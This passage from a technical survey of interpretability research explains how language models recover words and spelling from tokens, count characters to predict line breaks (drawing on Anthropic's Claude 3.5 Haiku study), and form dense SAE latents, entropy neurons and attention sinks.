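All these models learned from tokens, so they might detect words only because their vocabulary is full of them. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models on bytes instead, which for English text are single characters. When a model copied a string of English words without spaces, attention in its middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words. The researchers then averaged the vectors within short stretches of text and ran seven of the model's 28 layers on the averages alone. The byte model's performance hardly changed, while a token-based model did much worse under the same treatment. The byte model had some help with grouping, because its input included information about short strings of bytes and part of its training used groups of four.

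Token fragments are not human units, but much of the computation in the early layers goes into recovering human words from them. This supports the containment claim for words, and the byte models suggest that the text itself favours word-like units. However, the row of equals signs is a reason not to infer completeness.

### Learning to spell

A language model receives each token as an integer, which contains no letters, but knowing how tokens are spelled helps it predict acronyms, alphabetical lists, typing errors and passages where someone spells out a name. Rabe and colleagues added information about each token's characters to its input vector. Their models reached the same loss as standard models with about 8% less computation, so spelling helps with ordinary text, and standard models learn it less efficiently than they could.

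Text offers several clues to the letters in a token. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) cites training experiments that trace spelling knowledge partly to the tokenizer's merge rules and partly to meaning and grammar. Merge rules provide clues because they prevent some tokens from occurring side by side. If h and e always merge, for example, the token "h" never comes directly before the token "e" within a word. Grammar can help because a token used as a past-tense verb probably ends in "ed".

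To find out where models keep this information, Acharya and colleagues put words into a sentence with no question about them: "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." In all 16 open models they tested, probes on the word's own tokens identified its first, last and most frequent letters more accurately than simple guesses based on its length or set of letters. About 70% of this advantage was present in the input vectors, before any layer had run, though for first letters the share was a little over half.

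Asking about a letter added a second signal at the position where the model gives its answer. This signal appeared in the later layers and was stronger in larger models. Unlike the letters, word length couldn't be read from the word's own tokens any more accurately than such guesses allowed, but the probes could read it at the answer position after a question about length. Models may work out length only when asked about it. Acharya and colleagues didn't intervene on the models, so they can't tell whether the late signal comes from new computation or from putting stored information into a more readable form.

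### Why counting letters was hard

For a while, even the largest language models miscounted the Rs in "strawberry" as two. To answer correctly in one step, a model has to recover the letters in each token fragment, find the Rs and add them up across fragments. Doing this rarely helps a model predict ordinary text.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, 2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion weights how often a letter occurs in a word, allowing no intermediate steps. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than chance. Some nearly always answered "1". Yet probes recovered the right count from the vector at the end of the word more than 80% of the time. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the answer, but that parts of the last layers then suppress it.

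That conclusion may be too strong. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe can do well by detecting word length instead of a letter count. Acharya and colleagues found that probes for letter counts beat simple guesses only on examples chosen to rule out such shortcuts. Datta and colleagues also measured suppression only on questions that the models got wrong, where one would expect the last layers to favour a wrong answer.

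The tokenizer seems to be a large part of the problem. On CUTE, a set of tests on spelling and manipulating words, Wang and colleagues' byte models scored above 99%, while token-based models of the same sizes scored 70% to 81%. But information about letters isn't always enough. In a model of about 800 million weights, Rabe and colleagues' spelling-aware inputs raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, but the model still couldn't reverse any words.

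Newer models do much better on short words. Rabe and colleagues note that many now get the "strawberry" question right, although some leading models still failed small variations on it in late 2025. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with up to 32 billion weights. Several could tell almost perfectly whether a word contains a given letter. With four worked examples in the prompt, the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 gave the exact length of a string 96% of the time, against 70% for the 2-billion-weight version.

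The way a word is cut into tokens still affects the results. Without examples or written reasoning, accuracy at giving the length of English words fell from 98% for words of one token to 46% for words of six or more. Length may explain part of the drop, since words with more tokens are usually longer. But random strings of the same lengths as the English words were often easier, even though most of them could not have been in any model's training data. Tokenizers cut random strings into smaller pieces, which leaves fewer letters hidden inside each token.

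The best model in *SyntaxBench* succeeded only 6.75% of the time at extracting the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words. Few people could do this without a pencil either. Larni and colleagues didn't test the largest commercial models, which may do better.

### When a first-letter latent misses a word

Spelling is useful for testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because anyone can check whether a word starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (2024) compared SAE latents that seemed to track first letters with linear probes for the same letters. None of the SAEs it tested on Google's Gemma models did as well as the probes. One reason was feature absorption, in which, for example, a latent for "short" activates instead of the one for "starts with S".

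A simple case shows why training can favour this. Suppose that the model's activation for "short" is s + w, where s is a direction shared by all words that start with S, and w is a direction for this word. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE with separate latents for s and w can reconstruct the activation exactly, with a value of 1 for each. It can also do so with a single latent:

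s + w = √2 · (s + w)/√2

Here the latent's direction is (s + w)/√2 and its value is √2. This uses one active latent instead of two and lowers the sum of the values from 2 to about 1.41. An SAE trained to keep most values at zero will therefore tend to use the latent for "short" and leave the "starts with S" latent at zero.

The information about the first letter is still there, but in a latent that appears to represent only one word. In a case study, *A is for Absorption* found that such a latent affected the model's behaviour on first letters while the expected latent was inactive. Adjusting the SAE's settings reduced the problem without removing it. Researchers still use first-letter tasks to measure absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, counts how often the main latents for a letter miss words that start with it.

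Absorption matters for the completeness claim because it can produce latents that look like categories no person would use, such as "starts with S, except for 'short' and a few other words." In the example above, the model has an ordinary direction for S, and the exceptions come from the SAE.

### Tokens with almost no text behind them

Glitch tokens arise from the way the tokenizer is built. Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the network, and may use different text for it. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text, it can get its own token even if it hardly ever occurs in the network's training text. Merging can also leave behind fragments that almost always become part of a longer token. In either case, the token's input vector gets very little useful training, and the network's response to it can be erratic.

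The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that GPT-3 models often couldn't repeat it when asked. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) addressed how to find such under-trained tokens automatically.

A model has learned almost nothing about a glitch token, so the token isn't an alien concept, though it may look like one. GPT-3 had a token for "SolidGoldMagikarp" but almost no text from which to learn what it was. Llama-2-7b had plenty of text from which to learn the word "northeastern", even though it has no single token for it.

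## Counting characters to predict where a line breaks

A model can use the lengths of tokens to predict where a line will end. Emails, source code, court rulings and scanned articles often have a maximum line width, so a new line starts whenever the next word won't fit. A language model receives only integers, so it can't see the edge of the page as people can, but predicting the breaks correctly can reduce its loss by several bits per line.

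*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, predicts where a line will break. It gives an unusually detailed account of bookkeeping features, which track the text's position, length or format rather than what it is about.

### The task

The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and added new ones so that no line exceeded a chosen width, which ranged from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. At a width of 40, for example, the Gettysburg Address breaks after "Four score and seven years ago our", because "fathers" would bring the line to 42 characters. Because they had wrapped the text themselves, the researchers knew the exact number of characters in the line so far at every token. By the third line of a passage, Claude gave high probability to breaks in the right places at every width.

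Their main example is a three-line passage with a width of 50 characters. The third line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters and leaves room for 8. The next word is "aluminum", which takes 9 characters with its space and would bring the line to 51, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the element is tin, and " tin" brings the line to only 46, so the model should predict the word. The line has 42 characters so far in both versions, so the right prediction also depends on which element has that atomic number.

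The model also has to infer the line width. The passage's first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", didn't fit on it, so the width must be between 49 and 52 characters. The second line doesn't narrow this down. "Aluminum" would fit at a width of 51 or 52, so some uncertainty is reasonable. Claude gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

### Estimating the count

The input vectors contain information about each token's length. Claude uses attention to turn these lengths into a character count for the line. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and uses them to combine information from those positions.

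Five heads in the first layer produce a good initial estimate of the number of characters in the line so far. Each attends to the last line break while it is close, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. In one head that Gurnee and colleagues describe in detail, attention stays on the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, and the head's output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. By the time the head stops attending to the break, about eight tokens have passed, so its output indicates about 40 characters, at roughly five per token. The head then lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

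The other heads work similarly over different distances, and the residual stream adds up their outputs. Together, the five heads account for 93% of the variation in the true count. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate, and 11 heads across the two layers together account for 97%.

So Claude estimates the count from how many tokens have passed and how long such tokens usually are, then adjusts for the actual tokens' lengths, rather than going through the line letter by letter. Probes trained to read the exact count after these early layers were typically off by about five characters. Later layers make the estimate more accurate.

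### Why the count lies on a curve

A linear probe predicts the count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). The model might therefore store the count in the simplest way, along a single direction with higher counts further along it, but a linear probe can also read a count from a curve, as long as the curve keeps moving forward in one direction.

The researchers also used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several layers. Ten of its features responded to position in the line, each over its own range of character counts. At the word "called", for example, a feature for about 35 to 55 characters and another for about 45 to 65 were both active. The ranges get wider further along the line, and they overlap, so about two features are active at most counts. Dictionaries of different sizes produced very similar ranges, so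 the ten features are less likely to be an accident of one training run.

Next, Gurnee and colleagues averaged Claude's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages, which form a long, twisting curve in those dimensions. This curve is a manifold, because the count varies smoothly along it. The ten features are spread along the curve, and a mixture of the nearest two or three approximates any point between them well.

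With only one dimension, the model would have to fit 150 distinguishable character counts along a line. If each step were large enough to stand out from noise, the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors, so they can't rely on such large differences in length.

Using only one dimension also makes it hard to compare the count with the line width. An attention head scores how relevant an earlier position is by applying learned matrices to two vectors, one from the current position and one from the earlier position, and taking the dot product of the results. If the count i and the width k were single numbers, the score would be proportional to i × k. For a count of 45, the score at a width of 100 would be twice the score at a width of 50, even though the line is close to the margin only when the width is 50.

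A circle avoids this problem. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model places both quantities on a circle:

count i → (cos ωi, sin ωi)

width k → (cos ωk, sin ωk)

where ω sets how far around the circle one character goes. A head's matrices can rotate the count forward by d characters before the multiplication. The score is then

cos(ω(k − i − d))

This is highest when d characters remain (k − i = d). The same rotation works for every width, as long as the whole range of counts takes up less than one turn.

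At the other extreme, the model could give each of the 150 counts its own dimension, at right angles to all the others. This would make counts easy to tell apart, but it would use up many dimensions the model needs for other things. It would also discard the fact that 42 is close to 43. The estimate is often off by a few characters, and these small errors would change the vector as much as large ones.

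A curve in six dimensions gives neighbouring counts similar vectors, and its extra bends keep more distant counts apart better than a plain circle would. The bends also make some distant counts slightly similar again. To see where this pattern comes from, Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest, and the points settled into a curve with a similar pattern. The researchers call such curves optimal, which is true for simple models like this one, but they didn't show that no other way of representing counts would work as well for Claude.

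### From the count to the decision

At each line break, Claude stores the width of the line that just ended. Attention heads then compare this width with the number of characters so far in the current line, much as in the circle example. Before a head applies its matrices, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 (1 means they point the same way). Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

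One such head isn't enough, because its output would be much the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Claude uses several heads with different offsets, so that they are sensitive over different ranges. Their combined output gives a clear estimate of the characters remaining and lies on a curve that needs only two dimensions, probably because the range is shorter.

The model still has to compare the space left with the length of the word it expects. Near the end of the network, the vectors for these two quantities lie almost at right angles, which makes the comparison easy. As a simplification, write the relevant part of the activation as

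h = r u + l v

where r is the number of characters remaining, l is the length of the next word with its space, and u and v are directions of length 1 at right angles. Then

h · (v − u) = l − r

A single weighted sum is enough to decide whether to break the line. For " aluminum" the sum is 9 − 8 = 1, which is above zero, so the line should break. For " tin" it is 4 − 8 = −4, so the word fits.

In Claude the two sets of vectors curve slightly, but a flat boundary still works well. Given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors occur because Claude mispredicts the next word.

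Line length also affects which words Claude predicts. Some features that raise or lower the probability of a line break also make long tokens less likely, because the next token has to fit if the line continues. Other features track how much room was left at the end of the previous line. If a line stops eight characters short of the margin, the next word probably has at least eight letters, because a shorter one would have fitted on that line.

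Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how Claude combines the lengths of several earlier lines, or what it does when likely next words have different lengths. They also compared the model's probabilities for the next word at the end of a line with those for the same text without line breaks. A rule that gives the line break the probability of every word too long to fit doesn't explain all the differences.

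### Changing the count

To test whether Claude uses the curve, the researchers removed the dimensions that contain it from a single early layer. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. They also removed the same number of random dimensions as a comparison. This is good evidence that the model uses the count mainly to predict breaks, although small effects on other tokens, such as the words after a break, could be hard to see in an average.

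They also replaced the count of 42 in the aluminum example with other counts. For each new count c, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for c:

a′ = a − μ(42) + μ(c)

They did this in three adjacent early layers, and adjusted the token before "called" to match. The substitution changed whether Claude broke the line, even when the researchers restricted it to the six dimensions of the curve. Substituting a different estimate of the characters remaining, in the two dimensions that hold it, also changed whether Claude broke the line. These tests are stronger evidence than the removal, because removing information can disrupt a model in many ways, while the substitutions changed one quantity and the behaviour changed accordingly.

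The mechanism also suggested a way to disrupt the model's predictions. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break attend instead to the string "@@", which marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to both "@@" and the previous line break, and Claude predicted the next break much less reliably.

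To test how specific this effect was, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a break only moderately, and a break usually remained the most likely next token. A few had a much larger effect, and most of these were related to code or separators, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to disrupt the prediction more.

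Inserting "@@" in a line could also change Claude's answer when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was shorter. But if the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, Claude chose the other line, as expected if it was measuring from "@@".

Gurnee and colleagues compare these effects with visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter. In both cases, a normally informative cue leads to a wrong estimate of length. But the cues have little in common, since few people would think a line of text had become shorter because it contained "@@".

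### The same count in open models

Claude's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on it. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same representation in open models. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and checked whether each model's most likely next token contained a line break wherever one was due.

| Model family | Breaks predicted correctly |
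|---|---|
| GPT-2 (all sizes) | 12.3% to 19.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B and larger) | 60.7% to 67.8% |
| Gemma-2 | 71.1% to 78.1% |

Size doesn't explain the differences, since the largest GPT-2 model did much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that Pythia's training data contained more text with regular formatting, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their score counts only the places where a break is due, so it doesn't penalise a model for predicting breaks elsewhere.

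They then trained linear probes to read the count from each layer. The best probe reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. In every model tested, the best layer came after the first two. For most of the models, the average activations lay on a smooth curve with 94% to 98% of their variation in three dimensions. In Claude, the curve also had substantial structure in the next three dimensions.

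The shape of these curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because principal component analysis tends to produce wave-like patterns from any series of points that changes smoothly. A helix therefore doesn't by itself show that the model uses one to compute. Sinii and Balagansky acknowledge that their probes are correlational.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues found a helix-like curve in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B (*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, 2026). Three dimensions capture 96.8% of the variation. Removing them made the model's line breaks much less accurate at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions made almost no difference. Llama therefore uses information in these dimensions to break lines, as Claude does.

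Todd and colleagues then tried to improve Llama's performance by making the curve more regular. In tests with widths up to 300 characters, the original model's breaks missed the target width by 13.5 characters on average. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced this error to 4.6 characters. Training the model only to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, with no information about where to break lines, reduced it to 7.3.

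But when the researchers copied the cleaned-up helix into the original model, the average error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from other changes that the training made. The original model seems to depend on the curve, but irregularities in the curve aren't the main reason for its mistakes.

Other ordered quantities don't always have such simple representations. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found simple curves where the model could compute the quantity locally from the identity of a token. Where it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Character count doesn't fit this division well, because a model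 has to add up lengths from across the line but still represents the total on a clear curve. How often the task appears in training may also matter.

Sinii and Balagansky also searched public dictionaries of SAE latents for ones that track the character count. One latent in Llama-3.1-8B is most active about 62 characters into a line, and the peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive latents covered almost the whole line. Automatic labels, which a language model typically writes from texts on which a latent is active, often sounded plausible but didn't describe the latent's role in counting. That is because two passages on which the 62-character latent is active may have nothing in common except their position in the line, which is hard to notice without counting characters.

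The researchers at Anthropic had the same difficulty. They found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but couldn't tell from the examples how the features differed. The differences became clear only when they plotted each feature's activity against the known character counts in their wrapped text. A missing or misleading label is therefore poor evidence that a feature has no simple description.

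### A familiar quantity in an unfamiliar code

The count of characters since the last line break is a graspable concept, though not a named concept or a sorting concept. The maximum width, the space left and the length of the next word are just as easy to describe, and anyone writing a program to wrap text would probably use the same four quantities.

The substitution tests show that Claude uses the character count, so the count is a good counterexample to the completeness claim under the narrower readings of "human concept".

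People don't count characters while reading. Someone reading about aluminum has no reason to know that "called" ends at character 42, whereas in Claude the dimensions that hold the character count are active on most tokens. Even when writing, people usually just look at the space left on the page and judge whether the next word will fit. Claude has to estimate that space from token lengths and the positions of earlier line breaks. Its errors reflect this difference, as in the "@@" illusion.

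The code arguably does have a parallel in animals. Place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, and boundary cells fire when it is a particular distance from a wall. Gurnee and colleagues compare Claude's features for the character count to place cells, and its features for the space remaining in the line to boundary cells. In each case, many units with overlapping ranges cover a continuous quantity. The count features also have wider ranges at higher counts, which resembles how brains represent numbers.

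These similarities are real, but the researchers say the analogies aren't perfect. Place cells are individual neurons, while the count features are entries in a dictionary that researchers trained to describe Claude's activations. A place cell also helps an animal know where it is in a physical space that it can see and move through, but Claude has no such access to the page.

The parallel also doesn't show that Claude has a human concept of a line's end. Mice, which don't read or write, have place cells and boundary cells too. Gurnee and colleagues point to similar families of features in vision networks, in which each feature responds to a range of curve orientations. Overlapping ranges may simply be a good way for many kinds of systems to represent a continuous quantity. That would make Claude's representation less arbitrary than Scott Alexander's description of strange low-level machinery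 suggests, but it wouldn't make it specifically human.

A concept can be human even if the model represents it in an unfamiliar way. If researchers could record every neuron involved when a person sees that a word won't fit, the pattern would probably look just as strange to that person. What Claude and people measure, and when, is better evidence of a difference between them. Claude tracks character counts even in the middle of a sentence about chemistry, where a human reader would be thinking only about the chemistry.

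## Signals for position, confidence and the next token

Some things are useful for a language model to track at almost every token, such as the number of characters in the line, how far the sentence has run, what the passage is about, and how likely the next prediction is to be right. These signals fit poorly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose latents are meant to be active only rarely. Yet SAEs usually learn some dense latents, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These latents are often poorly labeled, and some researchers treated them as a flaw in SAE training and added penalties to remove them.

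### Latents that are active much of the time

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the sparse autoencoder (SAE) or from the model it describes. They trained an SAE on layer 25, the last layer of the small open model Gemma 2 2B, and found the directions that its dense latents cover. Then they set this part of the activations to zero and trained a new SAE on what was left. If dense latents were a product of SAE training, the new SAE should have developed its own, but it developed almost none. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, many dense latents appeared again. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

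So the model's activations contain directions that matter on a large share of tokens. The test doesn't show that each dense latent matches one signal in the model. Dense latents are often active together, so an SAE can reconstruct the activations equally well from mixtures of the model's own directions.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A likely reason is that a latent's value can't be negative. If some direction has the value +3 at one token and −2 at another, one latent can represent the +3, but the SAE needs a second latent, pointing the other way, for the −2. Sun and colleagues measured this with a score for each latent i:

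s(i) = the largest value of sim(eᵢ, eⱼ) × sim(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all other latents j

Here e is the direction a latent reads from the activations, d is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction, and sim is cosine similarity. Two exactly opposite latents score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, so it makes sense to treat a high-scoring pair as one quantity that can be positive or negative.

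The researchers then sorted the dense latents into six classes, using automatic tests with cutoffs that they chose for illustration.

| Class | What the latents track | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
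| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |
| Context-binding | Which of two topics the passage is on | More than 75% of steering flips in the right direction |
| Nullspace | Directions that barely affect the token scores | A share above 0.2 of the latent's reading direction |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it raises most, or of the 100 it lowers most |

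To study position latents, Sun and colleagues measured position from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the input. Latents for position in a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while latents for position in the whole input occur throughout the network. Tracking a sentence's length helps a model predict the next token, because a full stop becomes more likely as the sentence goes on. One paragraph latent did not respond to newlines that the researchers had inserted purely as formatting. It seems to track real paragraphs, so it is closer than Claude's character count to a category that writers use.

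Most single parts of speech, such as verbs, poorly predicted when a latent would be active. Nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs grouped together were a better predictor, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers. This group is close to what linguists call content words, as opposed to function words such as "the" and "in". The match is loose, though. For example, one latent in layer 2 was active on content words, but its opposite was active on proper nouns as well as function words.

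One pair of dense latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most, and has no obvious interpretation. The other dense latents have little in common with the first five components, so they don't seem to just cover the directions of greatest variance.

### Latents whose subject depends on the passage

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text. In one passage, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same pair separated text about healthcare from text about a press conference. Which latent in such a pair is active often changes when the text moves to a new topic or person.

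Sun and colleagues asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to describe the first of these latents from examples of text where the latent was active. Gemini gave specific descriptions, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, when the examples came from a single passage, and vague ones, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", when they came from different passages.

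One explanation is that the latent tracks a general property that is too abstract to describe easily. The other is that it has no fixed subject and works like a register, a slot in a computer's processor that holds different values at different times. Sun and colleagues call these latents context-binding because they may represent whatever the passage is about.

To test this, the researchers had Gemma continue passages of at least 400 tokens, first without steering and then while they steered it towards one latent of a pair or the other. To steer it, they removed the pair's directions from the activations and added back the chosen one at twice its strength from earlier in the passage. Gemini judged whether each continuation was more like the phrases that had activated the first latent or the second, or whether this was unclear.

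A flip was a case where steering changed the verdict. If steering only disturbed the text, about half of the flips should have gone the right way. For several pairs more than 75% did, and for one pair in layer 13, 81.5% did.

The researchers also had Gemini compare the continuations with phrases from other passages on which the same latents had been active. For the 11 pairs they report, between 53% and 80% of the verdicts were unclear, compared with 2% to 5% when the phrases came from the same passage. Steering towards a latent thus seems to bring up whatever that latent stood for in the current passage.

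Sun and colleagues caution that it is difficult to rule out a general property that nobody can interpret, and that their results don't prove that the model has a binding mechanism. The comparison between passages is also weaker than it looks, because any continuation shares names and subjects with its own passage. This makes it easier for a judge to match the continuation with that passage's phrases, whatever the steering did. The flips are better evidence, because both options came from the same passage.

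If the latents do work like registers, we couldn't label them with a fixed subject, but we could still easily describe their role as marking which of two things the passage is currently about. English words like "she" and "this" also refer to different things in different texts, and a dictionary explains them by their role.

### Lowering confidence without changing the guess

Cross-entropy loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a model benefits from lowering its confidence when its prediction is likely to be wrong. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how models can do this without changing which token they rank highest.

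Before the output matrix turns the last vector into token scores, normalisation rescales the vector to a roughly fixed length. In GPT-2 Small, the vector has 768 dimensions, but about a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the scores. Certain neurons in the last layer have large output weights and write almost entirely to these directions. This makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks its components in all other directions.

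Take a vector with only three entries, and suppose that normalisation always rescales it to length 10. The first entry becomes the score for " great" and the second the score for " good", while the output matrix ignores the third. If these are the only two tokens, the softmax gives:

(8, 6, 0) has length 10, so the scores stay at 8 and 6, and the probabilities are 88% and 12%.

(8, 6, 24) has length 26, so the scores shrink to 3.1 and 2.3, and the probabilities are 68% and 32%.

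The large third entry has made the model less confident, but " great" is still the most likely next token, because normalisation multiplies both scores by the same positive number and so can't change their order.

If the next token is " great", hedging raises the loss from 0.18 to 0.55 bits. If it is " good", hedging lowers the loss from 3.07 to 1.66 bits. Hedging this way therefore lowers the average loss if the model's first choice is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

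Researchers call such neurons entropy neurons, because entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. To test whether they work through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues held neurons at their average activity and measured the change in loss, first with normalisation free to respond and then with it prevented from responding. Preventing the response removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7b.

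In one web text, GPT-2 Small confidently but incorrectly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes". One of its strongest entropy neurons was active there and reduced the loss from this mistake. When the model's first choice is right, the same neuron slightly increases the loss, much as in the example with " great".

Repeated text also activates this neuron. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, and the model became much more confident the second time. When they kept the neuron's activity from rising above its earlier average, entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had evidently been reducing the model's confidence. The neuron's activity dropped when the researchers disabled attention heads that detect repetition, so it seems to respond to a signal that the text is repeating.

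A model can also hedge by moving its predictions toward how often each token occurs overall. In Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues found token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. Unexpectedly, one of them brings the model's probabilities closer to the overall frequencies by lowering the scores of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. The researchers' explanation is that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

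The nullspace latents that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma lie in the same kind of neglected directions. Only 0.4% of the latents in layer 25 qualified, but three quarters of those were dense, and these dense ones made up 40% of the layer's dense latents. Removing one of the nullspace latents lowered the entropy of the predictions far more than removing random latents. The effect shrank considerably when the researchers held normalisation constant.

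Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. These latents are named for where they lie, and the function of many is still unknown. The usual labelling methods help little, because the texts that activate them have no clear pattern and the tokens they promote are mostly under-trained. Confidence is an ordinary human concept, but nobody would find it in this part of the model by reading examples.

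### Why the first token gets so much attention

Sun and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining nullspace latents may carry a signal related to attention sinks. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. It is usually the first token in the input, which in many models is a special marker for the beginning of a text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to this marker in a typical prompt. In the 8-billion-weight version, 46% of heads gave the marker more than 80% of their attention, compared with 78% of heads in the 405-billion-weight version.

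Most explanations start from the fact that a head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so the head must attend to something even when its output wouldn't be useful. That output is a weighted sum of vectors, called values, from the positions the head attends to, and the first token's value is usually very small. A head that gives 95% of its weight to a value of length 0.1 and the rest to values of length 10 adds a vector no longer than 0.6, which leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

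Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that works much like an if–else statement. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes a head in Llama-2-7b that is active on code but attends almost only to the first token on ordinary prose.

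That work also proves that the sum-to-one rule can make a sink unavoidable. On a task where the model should act only when a trigger appears, for its error to approach zero, any one-layer model with ordinary attention must put nearly all its attention on a fixed token everywhere else. A model whose attention weights don't have to add up to 1 can do the task perfectly without a sink. The proof covers only this task and one layer, but experiments on language models are consistent with it. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that replacing the softmax with Softpick, a function without that rule, eliminated sinks in models with 340 million parameters.

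Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. In one version they kept the softmax but added a gate that could turn down each head's output depending on the input, which gave the heads another way to do nothing. Their measure of how common sinks are fell from 46% to 6%, and the model predicted text as well as before.

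Researchers disagree about why models need to keep so many heads quiet. Barbero and colleagues argue that without sinks, a deep network would mix information from different positions until their vectors became too similar. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other positions if they had removed the beginning marker. However, removing the marker may disrupt a model in other ways. It nearly tripled the loss in small models that the same researchers had trained with the marker always first.

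Sun, Canziani and colleagues think that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text and concentrate on nearby words. When they trained a model only on predictions that had at least about a thousand tokens before them, sinks fell from 46% to 13%. Barbero and colleagues found almost the opposite effect of length. Their models had hardly any sinks when trained on stretches of 128 tokens and many when trained on longer ones. Both results could be right, since the two groups varied different things in models of very different sizes, but no single explanation yet accounts for both.

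Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that some sinks in image models have values of normal size and pass the same information to every position. They didn't test language models, but their results are a reason to check a sink's value before concluding that the head is doing nothing.

Attention sinks usually occur with massive activations, a few entries in the residual stream that reach 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size, according to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026). In Llama-2-7b, Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced these activations to an MLP in the second of 32 layers. An MLP in the second-to-last layer cancels them by adding equally large values with the opposite sign.

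In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when they came first in a text, and few did so in other positions. The first token has nothing before it to attend to, so early attention layers transform it in the same fixed way in every text. Full stops and line breaks can also have massive activations, because some attention heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself.

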